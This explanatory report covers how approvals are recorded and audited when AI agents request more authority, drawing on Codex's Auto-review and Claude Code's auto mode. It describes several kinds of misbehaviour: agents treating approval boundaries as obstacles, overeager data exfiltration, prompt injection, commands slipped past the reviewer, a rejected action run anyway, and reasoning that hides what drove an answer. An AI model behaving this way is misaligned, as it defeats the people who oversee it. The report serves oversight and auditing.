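# What to record when an AI system asks for more authority

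## Requests for authority and the records they leave

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools. It runs commands, searches databases, sends emails or moves money for a person or an organisation, and whoever deploys it limits what it may do alone. When a task requires going beyond one of those limits, the agent can stop and ask for permission. That message is an authority request, and the person, group or separate AI system that answers it is the approver. The stakes vary widely. A programmer may let a coding agent run a test, or a company may let an agent make decisions that an employee used to make. In both cases the exchange leaves a record in a log, and an auditor or court investigating a year later may have little other evidence.

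### Authority and ability

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, define authority as the resources a party may use and the effects it may produce. A grant gives the agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation that either permits a single sensitive operation or enlarges the grant.

None of this depends on how capable the agent is. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu point out that a system can do a job accurately and still act outside its rights. They also insist that automated systems do not generate their own authority and must receive it from someone with the right to act.

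On their account, a system exercises authority when it commits resources or changes the state of something, but not when it only analyses or recommends. An AI system therefore holds authority over a consequential decision when its output settles the matter, for example when money is paid out without anyone approving it first. This distinction may be too simple, because, as the corporate IT trade publication TechTarget observes, the person who makes the final call may be working from a summary, score or shortlist that software prepared. Someone approving a request for authority is in this position, since the system making the request often also writes the case for granting it.

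Better planning would not eliminate these requests. Zhou and Zhang explain that the plan is often incomplete at delegation, and that the agent may discover a resource or pick a different tool only after seeing intermediate results. Bucci and Lu accept that an agent may need more authority during operation, and ask for explicit review of any expansion.

### Three routes to more authority

Take an invented insurer. Its claims agent reads a claim, compares it with the customer's policy and pays, and it may do this without sign-off up to $5,000. A human has to agree to anything larger. The agent now asks to have the limit raised to $25,000. (The company, the agent and the figures are made up for illustration.)

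The agent has asked for a standing rule, which would let it take future actions of one kind without requesting permission each time. It could have asked for less, such as approval to pay a single $12,000 claim, which would end once the claim was paid. A change of default or role would give the agent more authority than a standing rule. For example, the insurer might make it the usual handler of all household claims and leave people to deal with the complaints.

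The more authority a request would grant, the more the approver needs to know. An approver can read the file for the $12,000 claim. The new limit would cover next year's claims, which have no files yet, so its approver has to judge from the agent's past performance and some idea of how large claims differ from small ones. With a change of role, the approver also doesn't know how well the remaining checks will work once nobody looks at individual payments.

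All three routes can appear in one dialog box. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, reproduces the box a user sees before the agent runs a project's tests. The first option is a plain yes, which covers one run. The second also tells the agent not to ask again for commands of this form, and saves that rule for future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. The third switches the session to "auto mode", in which, according to Anthropic, a classifier handles the routine prompts instead of the user and blocks anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The last option is no.

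On most prompts, the user can attach a comment to a plain yes or no, but the options that save a rule or cover the rest of the session don't accept one. This matters for record-keeping because a user who lets the agent run the tests from now on has nowhere to explain why. The comment is meant to guide the agent, though, not to inform an auditor. Anthropic also offers the broader options only when the prompt can display everything they would allow, so the person who accepts a rule can see its scope.

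In Microsoft's identity system, Entra, an agent can itself request a change of role by asking for an "access package", a bundle that may contain group memberships, directory roles or permissions to use other software. According to Microsoft, an administrator sets between one and three approval stages and names the approvers beforehand. The access expires on a fixed date unless the agent's human sponsor obtains an extension.

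These routes can overlap in practice. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where agents help run scientific computations, with three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user applies them. At "autopilot", the agent acts without confirmation, but the developers have not set any class of action to that level. Agents may edit files in the user's project directories without asking, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because a write to the agent's own configuration could change its permissions. A user who approves what looks like one small file edit may therefore be changing what the agent can do by default.

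### Activity log, authorisation log, decision record

Computer systems have kept activity logs, which record what happened, for decades. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, a control on the content of audit records with a baseline from the US standards institute NIST, requires six things: the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of those involved. An entry in the insurer's log would show that the claims agent paid $18,000 to a certain customer at a certain minute.

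The authorisation log records what the rules or the approver allowed, including whether the agent had permission to pay. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) gives a formal version, in which a function checks each action before the agent takes it. The function takes in the proposed action, the agent's "passport" (its identity, capabilities and limits) and a set of written rules. It returns allow, deny or escalate, and a signed log entry that records the agent, tool, parameters, decision and time. The same inputs always produce the same answer because no language model is involved. If the passport has expired or the rules are unavailable, the function returns deny.

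The entry has no field for reasons. A check of this kind hardly needs one, because anybody who has the inputs and the rules can run the function again. But when the function returns "escalate" and a person decides, nobody can reproduce the decision that way.

An entry in the authorisation log also doesn't guarantee that the system acted on the decision. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a military officer who approves two requests to cancel strikes. The agent cancels one and then asks for approval again, while the other strike stays active in the plan. In a spacecraft-control scenario, a user selects "Reject" and the workflow submits the protected command anyway. The study looks for similar failures in systems that outsiders can access, including retail tools from an agent benchmark and public workflows on the automation platform n8n. It tests an approval and a rejection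 from the same starting state, then checks what changed in the system instead of asking a language model to judge. An auditor also has to compare the answer with its effect, which is possible only if the two are recorded in separate entries.

The third kind of record, the decision record, is rarer. It states why the approver answered as they did and what information they used. TechTarget distinguishes an audit trail from a decision trail, which would show what evidence was available, how the AI interpreted it, what the reviewer actually saw, what they accepted or rejected, and who owned the outcome. Technical designs have begun to include parts of this. *ANASSA* (2026), an architecture for AI agents that work with spatial data, includes the approver's role, the decision, any modification and the "evidence viewed" in its human authorisation record. Standards lag behind these designs. The IETF's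 *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), an Internet-Draft and so without official standing, notes that an earlier draft on agent authorisation sets minimum audit fields but defines no signed record of the authorisation decision itself.

English local government already has such a rule. When a council delegates certain decisions to an officer, *The Openness of Local Government Bodies Regulations 2014* require the officer to record the date, the decision, the reasons, and any alternatives considered and rejected. The duty covers decisions made under a general authorisation if they grant a permission or licence, affect an individual's rights, or commit sums that materially affect the council's finances. The public can inspect the written record for six years and the background papers for four. Obstructing an inspection without reasonable excuse is an offence, though the maximum fine is small.

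An authorisation record, in the broad sense, is everything kept about one request: the request itself, the relevant entries from both logs, and any decision record.

### What "approved, user 17, 14:02" leaves out

Suppose the insurer grants the higher limit and its system keeps a single line: "approved, user 17, 14:02". The line may well be true. It leaves out:

- the day
- what the agent asked for, and whether user 17 granted all of it
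- which kinds of claim the new limit covers, on what conditions, and until when
- who user 17 is, and whether setting settlement limits is part of that person's job
- what the agent offered in support, and which of it user 17 opened
- where the supporting figures came from
- what anybody knew that counted against the request
- whether user 17, or whoever supplied the figures, stood to gain from a yes
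- when user 17 started reading
- the reasons, and any alternative such as a limit of $10,000
- what the agent has paid out since

Some of these gaps are clerical, and a better log format would close them. The harder ones concern evidence, sources, conflicts and review time.

An auditor checks what evidence the approver had and whether it supports a grant this wide. A long run of correct payments under $5,000 is good evidence that the agent handles small claims well, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle $20,000 claims, which may involve injuries, lawyers or more patient fraudsters. The record has to include a copy of the evidence as it stood when the approver decided, because a link to a live dashboard will show the current numbers whenever someone opens it.

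The auditor wants to know who produced each source and whether the original still exists for comparison. If the agent compiled the figures on its own accuracy, the approver was relying on evidence from the party requesting authority. Zhou and Zhang add that a document can supply facts for a decision without having any standing to authorise it. A retrieved memo containing the line "the limit is now $25,000" is at most evidence, and the auditor will ask who wrote it.

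"Conflicts" covers both conflicting evidence and conflicts of interest. Conflicting evidence is known information that counts against the request, and the question is whether any existed and whether it reached the approver. England's *Openness of Local Government Bodies Regulations 2014* can miss such evidence because they define background papers as documents that disclose facts on which the decision is based and that the decision-maker relied on to a material extent. A report that counted against the request, but that the officer never opened, falls outside this definition. A conflict of interest is a stake in the outcome, and the auditor asks whether the requester, the approver, or a supplier of evidence had one. A vendor that charges the insurer per automated claim, for example, has such a stake. The regulations require the names of members who declared a conflict, but only where the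 officer acted under a specific express authorisation, and they don't require a record of the officer's own interests.

Review time is the logged interval between when the approver opens the material and when they decide. An auditor can use it to judge whether anyone could have read the file in that time. None of the record formats described above has a field for review time. Each has only a date or a single timestamp, and measuring the interval requires two. Even with both timestamps, the interval is only a proxy for deliberation, because the approver may have spent the time on something else.

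### Authorised, entitled, informed

An auditor can use whatever record exists to ask three questions about the insurer's new limit: whether a valid grant covered the action, whether the approver was entitled to give that grant, and whether the approval was informed.

The $18,000 payment was authorised if a grant covering claims of that kind and size was in force when the money left. The timing needs checking because an approval can expire while an action the agent prepared under it is still queued. If the text of the grant and the entry for the payment are both complete and unaltered, they are enough to establish whether the payment was authorised.

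To check whether an approver was entitled to grant authority, the auditor has to look at the insurer's own rules rather than at the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, requires that no link in a chain of delegation grant more than it received. If user 17 may personally settle claims up to $15,000, and no rule lets user 17 set limits for others, then the approval is invalid, however carefully user 17 considered it. The auditor can check this in staff directories and delegation schedules, provided that somebody kept the versions in force on the day of the approval.

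Both questions have definite answers because rules and documents create grants and job powers. A decision is informed if the person making it had the material information reasonably available and considered it. The record can show that the information was available, but not whether the person considered it. Suppose two managers open the same file at 13:40 and approve the request at 14:02. One works through the loss figures and decides that the risk is acceptable, while the other has the file open behind a video call. Their records are identical, so an auditor can't determine from them which manager was informed.

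Surapani and colleagues write that existing cryptographic methods reliably establish that the holder of a key signed, but proving that a human understood and intended the specific effect remains an open problem. One remedy they suggest is to have a person confirm consequential actions. This links approval to a particular payment more closely than a broad instruction does, but a click still doesn't show that the person understood what they approved, and user 17 was already in the loop. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, likewise holds that even a complete set of the required records cannot establish what the approver understood.

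A record can show that an approval was uninformed, for example if the loss figures never appeared on the approver's screen or the approver spent eleven seconds on forty pages, but it cannot prove that an approval was informed. The closest thing to evidence of that is probably a reason the approver wrote at the time that addresses the weakest figure in the file.

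## OpenAI's Codex: the record of one request by a coding agent

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. It reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands. On a programmer's own computer, it does this inside a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around whatever the agent runs. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox blocks the network and allows writing only in the project folder and temporary directories. The subfolder with Codex's settings for the project stays read-only. A separate setting, the approval policy, determines when Codex has to ask before acting.

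### From a blocked command to an answer

Suppose a programmer asks Codex to upgrade a payments library and run the tests. (The task is invented, but the steps follow OpenAI's documentation.) Codex has to download the new version, but the sandbox blocks the download. Codex can then ask to run the install command with network access.

OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a reference for developers who build their own interfaces to Codex, sets out the format of an approval request. Each request includes identifiers for the conversation, the turn (one round of work on a user's message) and the action. The command, the directory it would run in and the agent's reason are optional, so a request can reach the approver without a reason. If several commands are waiting for access to the same network destination, Codex may ask once for all of them, so an auditor may have to connect one approval to several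 actions.

By default, the request goes to the user. The user can accept it once, accept it for the rest of the session, or accept it and add a rule for commands of that kind. The user can also decline or cancel. None of these answers has a field for the user's reasons. Codex then runs the install command or drops it, and marks the entry completed, failed or declined.

An administrator can also write standing rules in advance, and these can include a reason. OpenAI (2026) published part of the configuration that its own engineers use. One of its rules lets Codex view pull requests (proposed code changes) without asking, and includes a one-line justification. When a user adds a rule from the prompt during a task, the record contains the rule but no reason.

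### A model as the approver

Until April 2026, Codex users could either answer frequent approval prompts or switch to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff responded to the prompts by writing a rule that allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers nearly anything a program can do. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

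OpenAI's alternative, Auto-review, sends the request to a second Codex agent, whose only job is to decide whether one specific action should run. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox and the rules about when to ask stay the same.

The reviewer receives the exact action that Codex proposes and a compact transcript, which typically contains the user's messages, the updates that Codex displayed, and the relevant tool calls with their results. Codex leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning, the text that a model generates before it answers, but includes the agent's justification. Cunningham's *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, a change to an early version of the reviewer's code, kept that justification in the description of the action and stopped Codex from repeating it as background.

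Leaving out the agent's reasoning probably helps, because the reviewer has to judge the request by what the agent did and displayed and can't be swayed by its private case for going ahead. But the omission probably has a drawback too, since the reasoning might have revealed what the agent was trying to do.

In an early version of the instructions, OpenAI told the reviewer to treat the transcript, the tool results and the planned action as untrusted evidence, and to be more cautious where material was missing. The reviewer had to return something close to a decision record, with a risk level, a score from 0 to 100, a rationale, and a list of evidence with a note on why each item mattered. The notifications that Codex sent to other programs were less detailed. An early version of their format included a status, but the score, risk level and rationale were optional, and there was no field for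 the evidence list.

Under its current policy, OpenAI lets low-risk and medium-risk actions proceed where the policy allows them, and always denies critical ones. A high-risk action can proceed only if the user has sufficiently authorised it and no rule forbids it. The reviewer may therefore have to decide whether "upgrade the library" also authorises the download. If the review itself fails, the action doesn't run. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial.

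After a denial, Codex receives the rationale and an instruction to find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row end the turn, as do ten within the last fifty reviews of the same turn. The user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. A record of an approved retry is wrong if it names only one approver, because the user and the reviewer both took part.

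### What Codex keeps, and where

The fullest record is on the user's computer. Codex saves session transcripts there by default, and OpenAI keeps the reviewer's transcripts in a "sessions" folder in the same place. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, a user can switch off the local history or cap its size. When the history exceeds the cap, Codex drops the oldest entries first. The person who approved a request may therefore also control whether any history of it remains.

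Codex can export a log of events to a company's own systems. The log covers user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network connections that Codex allowed or blocked. The export is off by default, and even when it is on, Codex removes the text of user prompts unless someone chooses to include it. An agent running with its network access off can't reach the company's log collector until an administrator makes an exception.

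An older version of OpenAI's documentation lists the exact fields. The decision event contains the name of the tool, an identifier for the call, the source of the decision, and the answer: approved, approved for the session, denied or aborted. The result event contains the same identifier, the call's arguments, its running time, its output, and whether it succeeded. An auditor can use the identifier to match each answer with what the system then did. In the cancelled-strike example from *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, that comparison would expose the failure.

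The documentation lists two possible sources for a decision, the configuration (a rule) and the user, but a March 2026 change to OpenAI's *codex-otel* (2026), the component that writes these events, added a third, the automated reviewer. An auditor who relies on the documentation won't know to look for the reviewer's approvals, and logs from older versions may not separate them from other approvals. The component also receives the account's ID and email address, which identify the account but not the person using it. The document agent's emails, discussed in a later section, were meant to solve this problem.

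Codex logs durations for API calls and tool runs. For approvals, OpenAI lists only a count of the answers. A company with its own interface to Codex could approximate review time, because Codex signals when a conversation starts waiting for approval and when the request is answered. The time between those signals would include any delay before the person noticed the prompt.

Codex times the reviewing model. rhan-oai (2026), in *[codex-analytics] guardian review TTFT plumbing and emission*, describes an analytics event that Codex generates for each automated review. The event contains the outcome, the risk assessment, details of the model and timing data. To limit exposure of private information, it omits the command, the file paths, the network destination, the rationale and the agent's justification. These omissions are sensible for product statistics, but an auditor who wants to know why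 the reviewer took nine seconds to approve has to find the rationale in the transcript on the user's machine.

Business customers also have a compliance export, which OpenAI's *Governance* describes as containing the prompts, the responses, the user, the time and the model. That list doesn't include approval decisions, although Elastic, whose software collects these logs, mentions tool calls among their contents. According to OpenAI's *new tools for chatgpt enterprise*, the files have been immutable since December 2025, but they leave out anyone who uses Codex through an API key. OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days at most. English councils have to keep an officer's written decision for six years, and a company that wants to keep Codex records that long has to copy the files out every month.

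OpenAI includes the text of prompts in its own exported logs, which the default settings for customers leave out. When its security software flags something unusual on an engineer's computer, an AI triage agent reads the original request, the approval decisions, the tool results and any network blocks, and passes its analysis to the security team. The logs help the team separate expected behaviour from honest mistakes and real threats.

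Someone auditing the approval of the install command, with every log switched on and copied in time, would find this:

| Content | If the user approved | If the reviewing model approved |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The request and the conversation around it; nothing on what the user read | The reviewer's session transcript, with its rationale |
| Sources | User messages, agent messages and tool results, each labelled by type | The same labels |
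| Conflicts | Absent | No field; the rationale may mention conflicting evidence |
| Review time | Absent | Logged, in an event that omits the rationale |

Neither column includes conflicts of interest, though both kinds of approver may have one. The user wants the task finished. OpenAI supplies both the agent making the request and the reviewer judging it, and sells the product by promising fewer interruptions. These facts don't make an approval wrong, but an auditor would want them recorded.

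The table also shows that Codex keeps a better record when a model decides than when a person does. The model reviewer has to write a rationale, and its transcript preserves the material it received, while Codex records only a single word for a person's decision.

### 713 approvals out of 720

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions instead of three, which fits the estimate that Auto-review stops for a person roughly 200 times less often.

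For a separate measurement, the researchers took a sample of internal requests from March 2026 that users had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. The figure measures agreement with people who had already said yes, and the sample contained no requests that a person had refused. Some of those people may not have looked closely, since Trębacz and colleagues themselves list fatigue and lack of expertise among the reasons why users approve commands they don't fully understand. (The next section looks at how people answer such prompts.)

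A reviewer that approved every request without reading it would score 100% on this test. The snapshot has a similar weakness, because its 99% approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous requests got through. If all seven denials were correct, a reviewer that catches 90.3% of dangerous requests would have faced about 7.75 of them among the 720 and let fewer than one through. With the same denials, a reviewer that catches only half would have faced 14 and let seven through.

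To estimate the share of bad requests the reviewer catches, the researchers needed requests they knew to be bad. Real traffic at OpenAI contains few of these, so they built synthetic ones. The reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of the cases of overeagerness, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted by sending data somewhere, weakening security or doing something irreversible.

The reviewer did better on prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. It denied 99.3% of cases that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering, the score fell to 90.2%. They explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That may be right, but the score then depends on what counts as serious, and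 an auditor would need to know who decided that.

These tests are much better evidence of review quality than the approval rate is, but they can't establish how many real dangerous requests the reviewer misses, because synthetic cases may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Seeded requests, which are known to be bad and are inserted among real ones, would come closer. An insurer could use the same method on user 17. Trębacz and colleagues also report that human and automated testers found ways to get commands past the reviewer, and they don't expect such a system to offer guarantees. The 9,280 actions inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer.

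The figures come from one version of the reviewer, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort. *The End of Code Review* (Vaughan, 2026), a June post on a developer's blog, reports that Codex now uses a specialised model called codex-auto-review. OpenAI's documentation still refers readers to the April results. If Vaughan is right, those results may not describe the current reviewer. An authorisation record should therefore name the model that made the decision and the version of the policy it applied.

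### What the agent's own reason is worth

In the install example, the approver may see a sentence such as "The tests need version 4.2 of the payments library," written by the same agent that is asking for approval. Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate reviewer partly because the main agent is optimised to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to "treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle to overcome". Even if the agent isn't deceitful, training that rewards finished tasks can favour requests that get approved over requests that fully inform the approver.

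A more basic doubt is whether the reasons a model states are the ones that produced its behaviour. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put hints in multiple-choice questions and, where a model had evidently used the hint, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Developers have since replaced both models, and a quiz is very different from a permission request, so the percentages don't carry over to Codex. Trębacz and colleagues concede that a model hiding its intent could still produce a request that looks harmless, and they recommend monitoring the model's reasoning as well. The experiment still weakens that remedy, because monitoring will catch only some of these cases if the reasoning can omit what drove an answer.

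A human approver may also find the agent's case more convincing than it deserves, because conversational AI systems can be persuasive. A Codex request has one optional field for a reason, so the agent has little room to persuade. The risk is greater for the insurer, whose claims agent might write several pages on why its limit should rise to $25,000 and then answer the approver's questions. An approver who finds that case persuasive has only weak evidence that the limit should rise.

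Even so, the record should include the agent's reason, because the approver can check it against facts without knowing whether the agent was sincere. The approver can look at whether the project's list of required software includes version 4.2 of the library, whether the log shows a failed download, and whether the host named in the request matches the library's official source. If the reason turns out to be false, the auditor has learned something about the agent that they could not have learned from a request without a reason.

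OpenAI's early instructions told the reviewer to make checks of this kind, such as finding out whether files exist and confirming how much a destructive command would affect, and to prefer concrete evidence to guesswork. The reviewer can still run read-only checks, but OpenAI says it rarely does. In many records, the transcript is probably the only evidence accompanying the stated reason.

A useful record would show the reason next to whatever the approver checked it against, or note that nobody checked it. This would also expose reasons that nobody can check, such as "needed to complete the task". The insurer can recompute an error rate from its own claims files, but it can't test a statement that the agent is ready for larger claims.

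## Claude Code: how people answer permission requests, and a change of default

Codex records a single word when a person answers a request, so you can't tell from its logs how closely people look before they answer. Anthropic has measured this for its coding agent, Claude Code, and in August 2026 it used the results to justify a new default. On its individual and team plans, new sessions now start in auto mode, where a classifier answers the requests that used to go to the user.

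### 97% of prompts, 61% of plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Five months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. The two figures may cover different users, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean people have become less careful.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer who received three bad requests in every hundred would also approve 97%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that a rate this high suggests many users click through by reflex. It calls this problem approval fatigue, meaning that after enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

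The best support for this reading is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The comparison is imperfect because a plan describes the work in ordinary prose before it starts, while a command comes up in the middle of a task and its danger may lie in one option the user has never seen. Users may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another design. Still, the figure shows that people are willing to refuse Claude when they have an opinion about what it proposes.

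Reading a proposal closely doesn't make someone's judgement independent, though. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts work through a policy question with an AI coding agent, which Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) identifies as Claude Code. At four points there were two defensible options. A coin flip determined which one the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% by chance. When they later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

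Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. But many of these analysts had taken their reasons from the agent, which makes an approver's written reason weaker evidence of an informed decision. An authorisation record should therefore keep the agent's case next to the approver's reason, so that an auditor can see how much the approver copied.

### How a standing rule hides later decisions

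Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets Claude run some shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of users with rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with practically no limit. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

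None of these commands counts towards the 97%, because Claude never asks about them. They also leave a less informative log. Claude Code can export an event for each permission decision, recording the tool, the answer and the source of the decision. The export is off by default, and Niemi notes in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* that it hides prompts and command details unless someone turns them on.

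Suppose a developer answers a prompt on Monday with "yes, and don't ask again" for Python commands. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, the log labels this choice "user_permanent". On Thursday, Claude runs a Python script that deletes a folder of customer data. The log marks Thursday's event as accepted, with "config" as the source. Claude Code also uses that label for company policy, grants that last one session, the current permission mode and tools that never need permission, and the event doesn't show which applied. An auditor can see that the deletion was allowed but can't trace it to Monday's decision without a copy of the developer's settings from Thursday.

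When another program runs Claude Code without a person at the keyboard, every later command that matches the rule also gets the label "user_permanent". If the user approves a rule once and 500 later commands match it, the log appears to contain 500 more approvals by the user.

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that developers can also share permission settings with everyone in their organisation by putting them under version control, which tracks changes to a project's files. This helps auditors because version control records the author and date of each change. One developer's rule can also settle requests for colleagues who never saw the original prompt.

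Unlike Codex, Claude Code can record how long each action waits for a permission decision, using an optional tracing feature that is still in beta. The later section on Utah warrants and Cigna claims covers what an auditor can conclude from these waiting times.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To find out whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

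The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Because the tester and the classifier judged the same command each time, the results form pairs. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two cells follow by subtraction:

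| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Whether the testers or the classifier did better depends on the 806 commands on which they disagreed. If they had been equally good, each would have been right on about half of these, so a split of 800 to 6 is too uneven to be chance.

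The table also shows that letting either the classifier or these testers block a command would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. The commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognize too.

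Testers also blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If testers who answered quickly got through more prompts, they would be overrepresented in the late group even if nobody's attention declined. Anthropic could rule this out by showing that it placed the command at random and that the two groups worked at similar speeds.

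Either way, an authorisation record should include how many requests the approver had already answered in that session. The number is easy to log, and an auditor would treat user 17's first decision of the morning differently from their sixtieth.

The testers in the experiment weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, which may have made them less careful than developers protecting their own work. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. With one command per tester, the study gives a rate for the whole group but almost no information about any individual. The vendor ran the sessions and recorded the answers, which makes the data somewhat independent of Anthropic, but Anthropic paid for the study and published its own summary. The summary doesn't list the commands or explain who decided that they were clearly dangerous.

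It also leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every action would have caught all 1,053 commands, but it would have been useless. Anthropic reported that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, so the current one is unlikely to be blocking indiscriminately. But the 89% and the 0.4% come from different tests, months apart.

None of these problems could easily explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%. The study is good evidence that a person clicking through prompts is a weak safeguard against an obviously dangerous command. It doesn't measure how well people do when they read every command because the system is important to them.

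### Seeding as an audit method

Anthropic's experiment used seeded requests in an artificial setting. An organisation can run the same test on its own approvers during normal work. Someone outside the approving team writes requests that should be denied and mixes them into the ordinary queue, in the usual format and at random times. The system is set up so that approving them has no effect, and it records how many bad requests each approver caught and how long each answer took.

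Airport security has long used this method under the name threat image projection. The software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener answers, the screen shows that the threat was artificial, and the screener can inspect the bag again without it. Airports can then measure how often screeners detect threats, which they couldn't do from ordinary traffic because real bombs are so rare. Many employers similarly send their staff fake phishing emails and record who clicks.

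For the insurer, a useful seeded request would resemble the one it worries about most. The claims agent might ask to raise its limit to $25,000 and support the request with an accuracy figure that covers only claims under $5,000. An approver who signs this either didn't read the file or didn't see the problem. This is better evidence of whether decisions are informed than any timestamp, because the organisation knows in advance what a reader should have noticed.

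One person receives too few seeds for a precise estimate. If user 17 receives 20 seeds in a year and catches 15, the best estimate of their catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. Pooling results across a department gives a more precise estimate but hides the one manager who approves everything.

Seeding can mislead in other ways. If the team that operates the agent also writes the seeds, it has a reason to make them easy. Approvers may learn to recognise the seeds by their style and then catch nothing else. Laboratory studies of visual search have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, so an approver who sees a bad request every week will probably be more alert than one who sees one every year. The measured rate is then better than it would be without seeding, which is an argument for seeding permanently.

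Each seed adds a false entry to the authorisation log, and an auditor who can't tell it from a genuine request may conclude that the agent tried something it never tried. The organisation should keep a sealed list of the seeds where neither the approvers nor the agent can read it, and give it to the auditor. It should also tell staff that seeding happens, but not when.

### The new default as a grant

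Auto mode began as a research preview on March 24, 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) records its general release on July 10. On August 7, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The change took effect on August 14, and Hall confirmed it that day in *PSA* (2026). On October 22, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow within a week on the same plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now describes auto mode as the starting mode for every interactive terminal and VS Code session in recent versions of Claude Code, on every plan.

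Claude didn't ask for the new default, but Anthropic's decision was still a very wide grant of authority, because it applies to every future session whose user leaves the setting alone. The conditions are fairly clear. Claude may take any action that the classifier doesn't block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier must never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, and a few others, such as deleting critical system folders, still need a person's approval. The grant has no expiry date, but a user can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut and an administrator can turn auto mode off.

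How much the change widened Claude's authority depends on the user. Users who had read every prompt lost that check unless they switched back. For users with a blanket rule for Python, the change added a check, because auto mode sets such rules aside and sends the commands to the classifier. Users who skipped prompts altogether had the most to gain from an added check, but Anthropic automatically moved only users who had never chosen a mode. It kept any default a user had set, and showed some of those users a one-time prompt to switch.

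The record of their consent is thin. They received a notice in the product, and sessions then started in auto mode. Claude Code logs an event when somebody changes the permission mode during a session, but starting a session in auto mode doesn't trigger that event. Newer logs for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for work outside programming, include the permission mode and the classifier's verdict. Anthropic says Cowork denies an action if the check can't run.

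The classifier also gives fewer reasons than OpenAI's reviewer. In the version that Anthropic described in March, a fast first stage answers yes or no with a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces. Most actions pass at this stage, so most approvals have no rationale to record. Only flagged actions go to a second stage, where the model reasons before it decides.

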